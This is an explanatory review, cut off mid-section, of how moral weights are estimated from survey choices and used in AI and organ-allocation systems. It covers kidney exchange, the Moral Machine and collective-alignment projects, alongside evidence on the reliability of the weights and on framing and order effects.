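# The stability of moral weights taken from surveys, and their use in AI

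## How survey answers become moral weights

A moral weight is a number that measures how much one feature of an option, such as life-years gained, counts for or against it in a moral choice. For about a decade researchers have estimated such numbers from surveys and built them into experimental AI systems. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, list work of this kind on self-driving cars, donated kidneys, food banks and hospital patients. The researchers doing this work hope that a program that has to favour some people over others will choose the same people the public would. That only works if survey answers are stable enough, and they can change with the wording of a question or from one day to the next.

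In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked several hundred people which of two invented patients should get priority when only one kidney is available. Each patient was described by eight features. In a sample pair, patient A has waited nine years, has four dependents and would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, while patient B has waited three years, has three dependents and would gain 15. The other five features were drinking, obesity, working hours after the operation, past serious crimes and the chance that the patient's body rejects the organ.

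This is a pairwise comparison, a question that asks which of two described options the respondent would choose. The answer is a stated preference, a choice made in a survey about a hypothetical case, so it doesn't affect who gets a kidney.

A program that allocates kidneys may contain a number for the chance of rejection, a prediction that doctors can compare with what happens to the patient. It may also contain a number for how much having a dependent child should count. This second number is a normative parameter, which is a number in an AI system that settles what the system ought to do rather than what it predicts. No later event will show that it is too high or too low, so the designers need another source for it, such as a survey.

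### From answers to weights

One answer reveals very little about a weight. Someone who picks patient A may care about life-years, or waiting time, or obesity. Researchers therefore ask dozens of comparisons with different mixtures of features and fit a formula to the whole set. The usual choice is a logistic choice model, which turns weighted differences between two options into the probability of choosing one of them:

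ln[P(A) / P(B)] = Σᵢ wᵢ × (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the respondent chooses patient A or patient B, and they add up to 1. Their ratio is the odds. The natural logarithm, ln, puts even odds at zero and gives two-to-one odds for A and two-to-one odds for B equal values with opposite signs. On the right, i runs through the features, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two patients' values on a feature, and wᵢ is its moral weight. Σ means that the products are added up. If the sum is S, then P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where e is about 2.718.

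Software takes the known features and answers and searches for the weights that make those answers most probable. Keswani and colleagues did this separately for each participant and each session, using 60 comparisons each time. They also had to define what a feature means, so they told participants that a patient who would live 7 years without a transplant and 15 years with one gains 8 life-years.

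Suppose, with invented numbers, that a respondent's weights are 0.10 per life-year gained and 0.40 per dependent child. Patient A would gain 8 more life-years than patient B, who has 2 more children. The extra life-years add 8 × 0.10 = 0.80 to A's score and the extra children add 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 to B's, so the two patients tie. If only the weight per child changed, a higher weight would put B ahead and a lower one would put A ahead.

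| Weight per child | A's lead from life-years | B's lead from children | Probability of choosing A | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | about 0.55 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | tie |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | about 0.45 | B |

The change from 0.55 to 0.45 makes a modest difference to a forecast of what people will answer, but a program that gives the kidney to the patient with the higher score always gives it to A in the top row and to B in the bottom row.

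The ratio of the weights gives the relative value of the features. If a child has a weight of 0.40 and a life-year has a weight of 0.10, one child counts for as much as four life-years. The absolute size of a weight is harder to interpret. Doubling both weights in the top row, to 0.20 for a life-year and 0.60 for a child, leaves a child worth three life-years but raises the probability of choosing A from 0.55 to 0.60. Large weights can therefore mean that a person cares a great deal about the features, or only that the person answers very consistently.

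Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built such answers into a program. They recruited 289 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to choose between patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). These features give eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28. The researchers used the 8,092 answers to estimate a score for each kind of patient with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that A beats B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores. This is the same as the logistic formula when the logarithm of each score is a weighted sum of the patient's features.

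The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank received a score of 1, and a 70-year-old with the same health and habits received 0.07. The model therefore predicts that about 93% of choices between these two would go to the younger patient. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, since multiplying all of them by ten would change no prediction. They reflect how often participants chose one patient over another, not how much more important they thought it was to save that patient. For example, a 30-year-old with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24, and Freedman and colleagues warn against reading this as a judgment that saving the healthy patient matters four times as much.

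Freedman and colleagues then put the scores into software for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade those donors with each other. Suppose one patient of blood type A has a donor of type B, and two patients of type B each have a donor of type A. Only one trade is possible, so one of the type-B patients will go without. The standard program picks between them arbitrarily. The modified program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then chooses the matching with the highest total score among those that reach that number. If the two type-B patients are 30 and 70 and otherwise alike, it gives the kidney to the 30-year-old. They used the scores only to break such ties, because nobody in the survey had compared, say, two patients of one kind with three of another. They presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend using the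 scores for real patients.

### Average marginal component effects

Researchers can also estimate weights without fitting a formula for how a person decides. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is how much a feature changes the probability that people choose an option, averaged over all other features. The experimenter draws each option's features at random. In the simplest design, the AMCE is then the percentage of options with the feature that people chose, minus the percentage of options without the feature that they chose. If respondents picked 60% of the patients who had children and 40% of those who had none, the AMCE of having children would be 0.20.

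The best-known AMCEs come from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving car crashes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) found that being young instead of elderly raised a character's probability of being spared by 0.49. Researchers have since used AMCEs to evaluate AI. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a language model as better aligned the closer its nine AMCEs are to those of the human players.

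Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) contrast the two approaches in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. Their study of how to allocate hospital beds during the COVID-19 pandemic assumed that people add up weighted features, while the Moral Machine's designers assumed no formula. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, confirm that estimating an average marginal component effect (AMCE) does not require preferences to be additive or linear. It does require that earlier questions do not affect later answers and that the order of the options on the screen makes no difference. Experimenters can test both assumptions.

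An AMCE doesn't require a formula, but it depends on the mix of cases in the survey as well as on the people who answered it. With the invented weight of 0.40 per child used above, two extra children raise a patient's chance from 0.50 to 0.69 against an otherwise identical rival. If the patient already stands to gain 20 more life-years than the rival, the same two children raise it only from 0.88 to 0.94. So the AMCE can fall from 0.19 to 0.06 because the pairs in the survey are more lopsided, even if the respondents' weights stay the same. This dependence is the main point of *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022). Most experimenters give every combination of features equal weight, but some combinations are more common than others among real patients.

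An AMCE also averages over people. If half the respondents favour parents and the other half disfavour them just as strongly, the result is zero, the same as if nobody cared. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) criticises researchers for often taking an AMCE close to zero as proof that a feature does not matter. A designer can put logistic weights into a program and score a pair of patients that no respondent saw, whereas an AMCE describes an average over many pairs and gives no score for a particular one.

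### Four things that can hold still or move

A finding that moral preferences are unstable can refer to a change in a single answer, one person's weights, the average weights of a population, or the AI's final decision. It matters which of these changed, because they can change separately.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measure response stability, the share of times a person gives their more frequent answer to a repeated question. Someone who picks the same patient in 8 of 10 repetitions is 80% stable, and the lowest possible value is 50%. A changed answer need not mean a changed weight, because the logistic model predicts that answers to close cases will vary even when the weights stay the same. For example, a respondent with fixed weights and a 0.55 probability of choosing A will give different answers on two occasions about half the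 time.

Testing whether a person's weights have changed requires fitting them again to answers from another session. Keswani and colleagues define model stability as how closely the choices predicted by the two sets of weights agree. They compare the predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and subtract the agreement expected by chance. A person could have high model stability but low response stability if the repeated questions happened to be close calls.

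The average weight in a population can stay the same while individuals' weights change. If half of the respondents shift from 0.40 per child to 0.50 and the other half shift from 0.40 to 0.30, the average is still 0.40. The average can also change when nobody changes their mind, because a new survey recruits different people. Whether an average is the right summary depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many people's answers or weights into one decision rule.

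The AI's decision changes only when the ranking of the options changes. Freedman and colleagues tested this in simulations by replacing their estimated scores, which ran from 1 down to 0.003, with evenly spaced scores from 1 to 0.993 in the same order. The program matched each kind of patient about as often as before, which is reassuring for a program that only breaks ties. But in the invented example, shifting one weight by 0.10 in either direction was enough to decide who got the kidney. A designer cannot tell from the weights alone whether a shift like that would affect the decision.

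### Reliability and validity

Survey researchers call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what they meant to measure. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), random error lowers reliability by scattering repeated results, and systematic error lowers validity by pushing results in the same direction each time.

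Random errors, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong patient, largely cancel out with enough respondents, but systematic errors do not. Before their main survey, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people which features a kidney policy ought to consider, and 80 of the answers concerned age. The instructions had given age as an example, and the researchers concede that this probably influenced the answers. Repeating the survey with the same instructions would presumably introduce the same bias. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, notes that a measure can be reliable without being valid.

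Experimenters usually express a shift between two groups as an effect size d, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers. A d of 0.5 means the averages lie half a standard deviation apart. In *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, Lakens (2013) calls the usual labels of small (0.2), medium (0.5) and large (0.8) arbitrary, and adds that a small effect can have large consequences.

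Test-retest reliability is how closely people's answers agree when researchers ask them the same questions again. Researchers often report it as a correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement in how people rank relative to one another. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks for established psychological tests.

The two figures measure different kinds of change. If every respondent comes to value children more by the same amount, d can be large while the test-retest correlation stays at 1. If respondents swap answers with one another, the correlation drops but d is zero, because the average does not change.

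Low reliability also limits what anyone can show about validity. According to *From Prompts to Constructs*, a test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot show a correlation above √0.40, or about 0.63, with anything else, however good the underlying idea. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, reported test-retest reliability. Boerstler and colleagues observe that surveys meant to teach AI systems people's moral preferences almost always ask each person each question just once. A designer using such a survey cannot tell whether an answer reflects a lasting conviction or a passing one.

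Repeating the survey would not fix every problem, because the question itself may leave out what people care about. Flanigan and Si identify two assumptions in forced pairwise comparisons. The first is that judgments about single cases are enough to show how a person wants the whole rule to behave. Somebody may want a rule that does not burden one group far more than others, but whether a given choice fits that wish depends on what the rule does in all the other cases, so a choice between two patients gives them no way to express it. The second assumption is that people can always decide. A person may be torn between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers, while most people are indifferent between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag. The standard model represents both cases the same way, with a near-zero difference in scores and a roughly equal chance of either answer.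 The tie in the invented kidney example could be either. A respondent who is torn might well want the program to hand the case to a human being, but the fitted weights would not show this.

Moral weights from surveys raise two questions. The first is whether the numbers stay the same when the wording, the answer options, the day, the country or the decade changes. The second is whether stable numbers would have any authority over what an AI does. Stability alone would not give them that authority, since a whole population can hold a prejudice very steadily. Awad and colleagues faced the second question when players of the Moral Machine wanted cars to spare the young, a preference about as strong as any that surveys find. The German ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow the public on this, but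 that those who don't will have to explain why and should expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

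## Systems that have used public moral judgments

The Moral Machine began as a study of what people think a self-driving car should do. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that bases the car's decisions directly on the same survey answers. Other projects have given survey answers a smaller role. Freedman and colleagues used them only to break ties, the US transplant network passed them to a committee, and AI companies have used them to write or revise instructions for chatbots.

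### Letting the weights decide

The data came from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, who made 18,254,285 choices about which of two groups a car with failed brakes should spare. Twenty-two features describe each group: whether its members are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 character types, such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs. The researchers added the total number of characters as a 23rd feature.

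They then fitted a separate set of 23 weights to each visitor's answers. The formula is a close relative of the logistic choice model:

P(A) = Φ(S)

S is again the weighted sum of the differences between the options, and Φ(S) is the share of a standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution that lies below S. When S is 1, the probability is about 0.84.

A car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models, so the next step merges them into one. The merged model's weight for each feature is the average of the visitors' weights for that feature. In a dilemma, the system scores each option by multiplying its features by these average weights and adding up the products, then picks the option with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intended the system for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

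This can be called a vote, even though nobody counts ballots, because of a theorem that Noothigattu and colleagues prove. Different ways of counting votes often elect different winners from the same ballots. But once the voters have been merged into a single model of this kind, any method that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will select the option with the highest average score, at least as a joint winner. The earlier decision to average the weights therefore matters more than the choice of counting method.

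To test the averaging, the researchers compared the averaged model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas with the result of a simulated vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and in 95.1% of cases with ten. These figures show that little is lost when one model replaces 1.3 million, but they do not measure how well the individual models predicted people's choices. The researchers could not check that because they did not know what the visitors would have chosen in the test dilemmas.

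The fitted weights may be unreliable, because each visitor answered about 14 questions on average, fewer than the 23 weights fitted to the answers. In a simulation with artificial voters, 20 features and known weights, the fitted models picked the right winner 74.6% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 88.2% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few and that some visitors were probably careless or poorly informed. They expect much of this noise to cancel out in the average, but averaging would not remove an error that most visitors share.

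The car system ran only on stored data. Some of the same researchers also applied the method to food donations with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. The options were hundreds of organisations, such as food pantries, that could receive a donation. The voters were a few dozen people with a stake in the outcome: donors, recipients, volunteer drivers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices.

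*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving program trained to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right when braking can no longer prevent a collision. Human raters looked at pairs of manoeuvres and picked the more ethical one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores each action. They then trained the driving program to earn a high reward, with 70% of the reward based on this score and 30% on built-in safety rules.

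Mbrice and colleagues tested a program trained with human feedback, using 200 invented scenarios and two raters recruited from a college population. In one version, they defined the correct action as the one that harmed the fewest pedestrians. The trained program chose it in only 42.5% of the test scenarios, although always swerving left would have been correct in half of all the scenarios. The program often chose self-sacrifice instead, which the raters had favoured, and its accuracy improved substantially when the researchers removed the human feedback. They conclude that such training picks up ethics as people live it. Two people can't support a claim that broad, as the researchers concede when they discuss the raters. The experiment does show how strongly a very small survey can influence a program when nobody reviews the answers before they are used in training.

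### Breaking ties

Freedman and colleagues used their survey weights only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants, but in their simulations this still made a large difference to some patients.

The standard and modified programs each ran 20 times, over five simulated years of daily matching. Both found a match for about 61.7% of the patients who entered. The standard program treated all eight kinds of patient about equally. The modified one matched the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank nearly twice as often as the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. Almost all of the effect fell on patients who were hard to match because they had blood type O or because their donor had type AB. There were usually enough kidneys for everyone else.

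Only the order of the scores has much effect on the program's results, but that order can depend on how researchers fit the formula. Freedman and colleagues published two sets of scores from the same answers. When they gave each kind of patient its own score, the 30-year-old with skin cancer in remission scored higher (0.24) than the healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker (0.10). When they built the scores up from one weight per feature, the drinker scored higher in the published figures (0.29 to 0.13). This reversal may be an error in the table, because participants had chosen the cancer patient more often. The simulations used the first set, but if the second set is right, the researchers' choice of how to fit the formula would determine which of these two patients gets the kidney.

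### Giving the weights to a committee

The clearest real-world case is the scoring of transplant patients in the United States, which involves no machine learning. In 2018, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's rules for distributing donated organs, decided to rank patients by a single score from 0 to 100, starting with lung transplants. Each patient gets a rating from 0 to 100 on every attribute, and the score is the sum of these ratings, each multiplied by its attribute's weight. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so a patient rated 75.608 for urgency gets 75.608 × 25% = 18.902 points for it.

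*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how the network sought help choosing the weights. In an online exercise that closed in October 2020, 196 people compared the attributes two at a time. The network had advertised it to transplant professionals, patients, their families and anyone else who was interested. In this method, called the analytic hierarchy process, participants compare the importance of the attributes themselves, whereas in the surveys described so far they picked one of two patients who differed in many ways. If there were only two attributes and someone rated one as three times as important as the other, the weights would be 75% and 25%.

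The lung committee kept most of the results. The new policy took effect on March 9, 2023, according to Transplant Living's *New lung allocation policy in effect*. The network has since changed the weights once.

| Part of the score | Exercise in 2020 | Policy from 2023 | After the later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | about 25% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after the transplant | about 25% | 25% | 23.6% |
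| Being under 18 | 20% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find | unclear | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having donated an organ in the past | about 12% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Short distance to the donor ("placement efficiency") | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The biology entry is unclear because Miller and Alcorn report about 40%, but the other five results already add up to about 92%.

The exercise was less decisive than the match between the first two columns of figures suggests. The committee also had simulations of ten sets of weights, and it kept survey results that did well in them. Giving survival before and after the transplant 25% each, for instance, produced the best overall survival in the second round of simulations. Raising the weight for children above 20% did little more to improve their chances of a transplant. The committee overruled the participants where it disagreed with them, cutting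 the weight for past donors from about 12% to 5%. It did so because these patients are very rare, a higher weight would have taken points from something else, and the urgency rating should already reflect any harm from the donation. The cut is large for the few people affected, since seven points are worth as much as 28 points on the 100-point urgency rating.

The exercise helped to overturn the old priorities. Researchers had calculated that the previous rules implicitly gave distance a weight of 81% for adult donors, while the participants gave it 10%. The second round of simulations produced 435 waiting-list deaths under the old rules. When the two kinds of survival counted equally, deaths fell to 260 with a 10% weight on distance, 269 with 15% and 280 with 20%.

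The 10% weight on distance lasted less than three years. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, explains why. In October 2025, HRSA reported that hospitals were increasingly receiving lungs out of the official order, and that the rise coincided with the new policy. The network's board then used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on distance to 15% and shrink all the others in proportion. The patient in the example above now gets about 17.85 points for urgency instead of 18.90.

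The stated reasons for the change were logistics and compliance, not a change in what people thought about distance. In comments that HRSA published in July 2026, the New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium objected that the board had acted without a recommendation from the lung committee. It contrasted the decision with the original process, which involved nearly 200 clinicians, patients and administrators. The new weights were already in effect when the public was commenting on them.

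The network ran a larger exercise for kidneys in early 2022, with 431 participants. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 65% worked at transplant hospitals, 10% were patients and 1% belonged to the general public or other groups. Larkin warns the committee that this "is not a public opinion survey". Because the overall figures lean towards the views of hospital staff, she also gives results that count six groups of participants equally. Medical urgency ranked first and a short distance to the donor ranked last. The comments show that the attributes were hard to separate. One participant objected to choosing between a child and a patient likely to keep the kidney for many years, since children can usually be expected to do that anyway. *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (Messick, 2024) reports that the network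 has run a similar exercise for hearts.

### Rewriting the instructions of language models

Companies steer chatbots partly with written principles and partly with examples of good and bad answers. Public opinion has to be turned into one of these before it can change how a chatbot behaves, because a chatbot has no obvious place for a numerical moral weight, such as a weight per dependent child.

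In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and added statements of their own. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a list of principles, known as a constitution, and trained a model to follow it. The votes helped to decide what the constitution said, but the model's behaviour also depended on how the training applied it.

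OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries each judged between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects. Each request came with four possible answers. Participants ranked the answers, explained their rankings, and wrote and scored criteria for a good answer. All of them had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

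OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is a rate of agreement, not a moral weight, and it depends on how the ranking model interprets the Model Spec, which leaves a lot open. OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might interpret it differently.

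The company tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and tested whether that wording brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the answers and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed things the model missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect hint of suicidal intent. However, this second method becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

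OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy and product plans. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. The participants also had not weighed the principles against each other, so someone could favour allowing erotica, for instance, without having to think about children's safety. After this process, it is hard to trace any sentence in the Model Spec back to a number in the survey.

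OpenAI has since returned to the same requests. Its alignment blog describes ratings of separate criteria, in which participants chose a number from 0 to 10 to show how much they cared. A plus sign meant that the answer should do what the criterion described, and a minus sign meant that it should not. These ratings are closer to moral weights than the rankings were, but only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so there is no second rating to compare with theirs. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods in which OpenAI is investing.

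Researchers have also proposed a more numerical approach, which is to train a model until its answers are spread in the same way as a population's. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a moral question. A model that always gives the most popular answer would say yes every time, whereas a matched model would say yes 60% of the time. Training can aim for this by minimising the following quantity, where p is the share of people who say yes and q is the model's probability of saying yes:

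−p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

It is smallest when q equals p. A model matched to the survey in this way is less sensitive to small shifts in the results than one that follows the majority. If a new wording moves the share of yes answers from 52% to 48%, the matched model's probability of answering yes falls by four percentage points, while the majority model switches from yes to no. But the matched model chooses its answer at random. That may suit a chatbot describing what people think, but a patient might reasonably object to missing out on a kidney by chance.

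### Which projects checked the answers

As far as their published accounts show, none of these projects asked the same people the same questions again on a later day before using the results. Several guarded against simpler problems.

Freedman and colleagues showed the 28 pairs of patients in random order and swapped the positions on the screen for half of the participants, so a habit of clicking the upper patient should not favour one kind of patient. However, each participant judged each pair only once.

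Johnston and colleagues were more thorough in their study of hospital beds. Their 193 participants answered one set of questions picked by an algorithm and another picked at random, and could say that they were indifferent. The researchers varied which set came first and put unrelated questions in between. At the end, participants chose between the two policies that the program had recommended based on their two sets of answers. The researchers could therefore compare the program's conclusions with what people wanted, which was not possible with the Moral Machine data. But they were testing a way of asking questions, and no hospital used the result.

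Mbrice and colleagues had two people use the team's written rules to determine the correct action in each scenario, and revised the rules when the two disagreed. They did not record how often this happened, and the check tested the rules rather than the raters' preferences.

OpenAI checked its analysis by using two automated methods to find proposals in the same answers, one that looked at many conversations at once and one that looked at each separately. The proposals overlapped substantially. The company notes that its choice of requests shaped the feedback it received.

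The kidney exercise included an unplanned change of wording. Four days after it opened, the network rewrote its description of "a very nearby candidate" to make clear that the other patient was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. Earlier respondents had therefore judged a vaguer description than later ones.

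## Experiments on wording, framing and order

The transplant network's kidney exercise can't show what its change of wording did, because the people who answered before the change may have held different views from those who answered after it. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly dividing participants into groups and giving each group the same facts, but in different words or in a different order. With enough participants, the groups start out with similar views, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the presentation. Researchers call it a framing effect when different words for the same facts change the answers, and an order effect when the order of the cases changes them.

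### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing experiment is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants imagine an outbreak that will kill 600 people if nobody acts, and choose between two programs. One group reads that Program A will save 200 people, while Program B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under Program C, while Program D has a 1/3 chance of no deaths and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths.

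A and C are the same program, since saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 to die, and B and D are the same gamble. Yet 72% of the first group chose A, while 22% of the second group chose C. A health ministry that followed the majority would take the sure option if it asked the first group and the gamble if it asked the second.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled published experiments that described the same options once by their good outcomes and once by their bad ones. The decision had to affect somebody other than the participant. Of 3,613 articles, they kept 109, which reported 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When different groups saw the two descriptions, the average effect size was d = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57).

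The published record probably exaggerates the effect, because journals are more likely to print striking results. McDonald and colleagues plotted each result against its precision and found that small experiments with weak effects were largely missing. Suspiciously many results also lay near the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they used the trim and fill method, which added 93 hypothetical results to make the plot symmetrical, the average fell to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28). This correction is an educated guess about unseen experiments, and a plot can also be lopsided because the small experiments used scenarios that produce stronger effects. McDonald and colleagues conclude that the effect is between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation.

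An effect size says little about choices until someone converts it. For a question with two answers, an approximate rule is:

change in log-odds = 1.81 × d

The log-odds are the left-hand side of the logistic choice model, and 1.81 is the standard deviation of the logistic distribution behind that model. Multiplying d by 1.81 gives the change in log-odds. From an even split, a d of 0.50 raises the log-odds from 0 to about 0.91, so 71% choose A. A d of 0.22 raises them to about 0.40, so 60% choose A.

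| Share choosing A in one wording | Share in a more favourable wording, d = 0.22 | Share in a more favourable wording, d = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 70% | 78% | 85% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |

The rule assumes that people's underlying attitudes follow that curve and are equally spread out in both groups, so the percentages are approximate. If every respondent had the weights from the invented kidney example (0.40 per child and 0.10 per life-year), a wording that favoured patient A by d = 0.22 would help A about as much as one more child or four more life-years. A wording effect of d = 0.50 would help A about as much as nine more life-years. The effect in the original disease experiment was far larger than the average, since 72% and 22% correspond to a d of about 1.2.

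The pooled results vary much more than chance would explain, and McDonald and colleagues mostly could not find out why. The effect was about as large when lives were at stake (0.51) as when they were not (0.43), and it barely differed between students and other people or between online and laboratory studies. The original disease problem gave somewhat larger effects (0.55) than all other scenarios together (0.46).

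The similarity of the scenarios is a bigger problem for anyone designing a survey for an AI system. Of the 243 effect sizes in that comparison, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from close variants of it, so about 85% of the evidence comes from one kind of question, a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Choosing between two kidney patients involves no such gamble, so neither 0.22 nor 0.50 is a good forecast of how much framing would change the answers to a kidney survey. But such surveys do contain frames. Keswani and colleagues gave the chance that a patient's body would reject the organ, and could just as accurately have given the chance that it would accept the organ. Only an experiment with both versions would show how much the weight on that feature depends on the wording.

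### The order of the cases

Most order experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming some people would save others. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person into its path. People usually judge pushing the person more harshly than diverting the trolley.

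Petrinovich and O'Neill reported order effects in trolley dilemmas in 1996. Their groups had only 30 and 29 people, according to the review *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, but later experiments were much larger. In *Wording effects in moral judgments* (2010), O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong had 740 people in the United States rate the switch case, the footbridge case and a third trolley case from 1 (acceptable) to 9 (unacceptable). The average rating across all three cases was 3.73 when the switch case came first and 4.90 when it came last.

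Judging one case can make later judgments stricter or, to a smaller degree, more lenient. In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) used a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for switching was 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they had just judged a harsher case (d = 0.62). The average for pushing was 5.5 when people saw it first and 5.2 when they saw it second (d = 0.18). *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* compares the effect to a ratchet that can make later judgments stricter but not more lenient, which is only roughly right because the softening for pushing was small but real.

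*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups, even though moral philosophers have argued about trolley cases for decades and many would recognise the footbridge case from its first sentence. The 2015 experiment tested expertise under more favourable conditions. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group received instructions to think of arguments on both sides and to consider how they would respond if the case were worded differently, and then had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared.

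Participants with these instructions took about twice as long to answer, but the order effects did not shrink. Across all participants, 24% rated pushing and switching as equally bad when switching came first, compared with 45% when it came second. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these issues were no less affected by order than the others, and neither were those who reported a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated their two trolley cases as equally bad was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. This gap was larger than among the other philosophers, but with 99 specialists the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

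The same people also answered versions of the disease problem. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they found these results surprising and still suspect that some level of expertise must protect people from such effects. Their experiment tested only a short pause in front of a screen, so it doesn't show what an hour of argument with other people would do.

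In a later experiment, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. One was the decoy effect, in which adding an option that few people want changes how they judge the others. Overall, the philosophers' judgments moved slightly less than the laypeople's, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease-style framing clearly affected the philosophers, but a simpler change of wording had no significant effect on them. In a story about diverting a shark, laypeople agreed more with the action if its stated result was "the five swimmers being saved" rather than "the fisherman being killed".

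Surveys for AI systems ask each person many questions in a row, so order effects could easily affect the weights. Estimates of average marginal component effects depend on the assumption that earlier questions do not affect later answers, and that assumption fails in trolley experiments. Freedman and colleagues showed their 28 pairs of patients in random order, which prevents one sequence from favouring one kind of patient throughout the survey. The average then combines answers from many sequences, but an individual's weights still depend on the sequence that person happened to get, and the data do not show which sequence reveals what the person really thinks.

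### Near-synonyms and foreign languages

O'Hara and colleagues mainly studied whether changing a single word affects moral judgments. Some researchers ask whether an act is wrong, others whether it is inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and it was unclear whether their results could be compared. Each participant judged 15 stories using only one of these four adjectives, and half of the participants saw the word "morally" before it.

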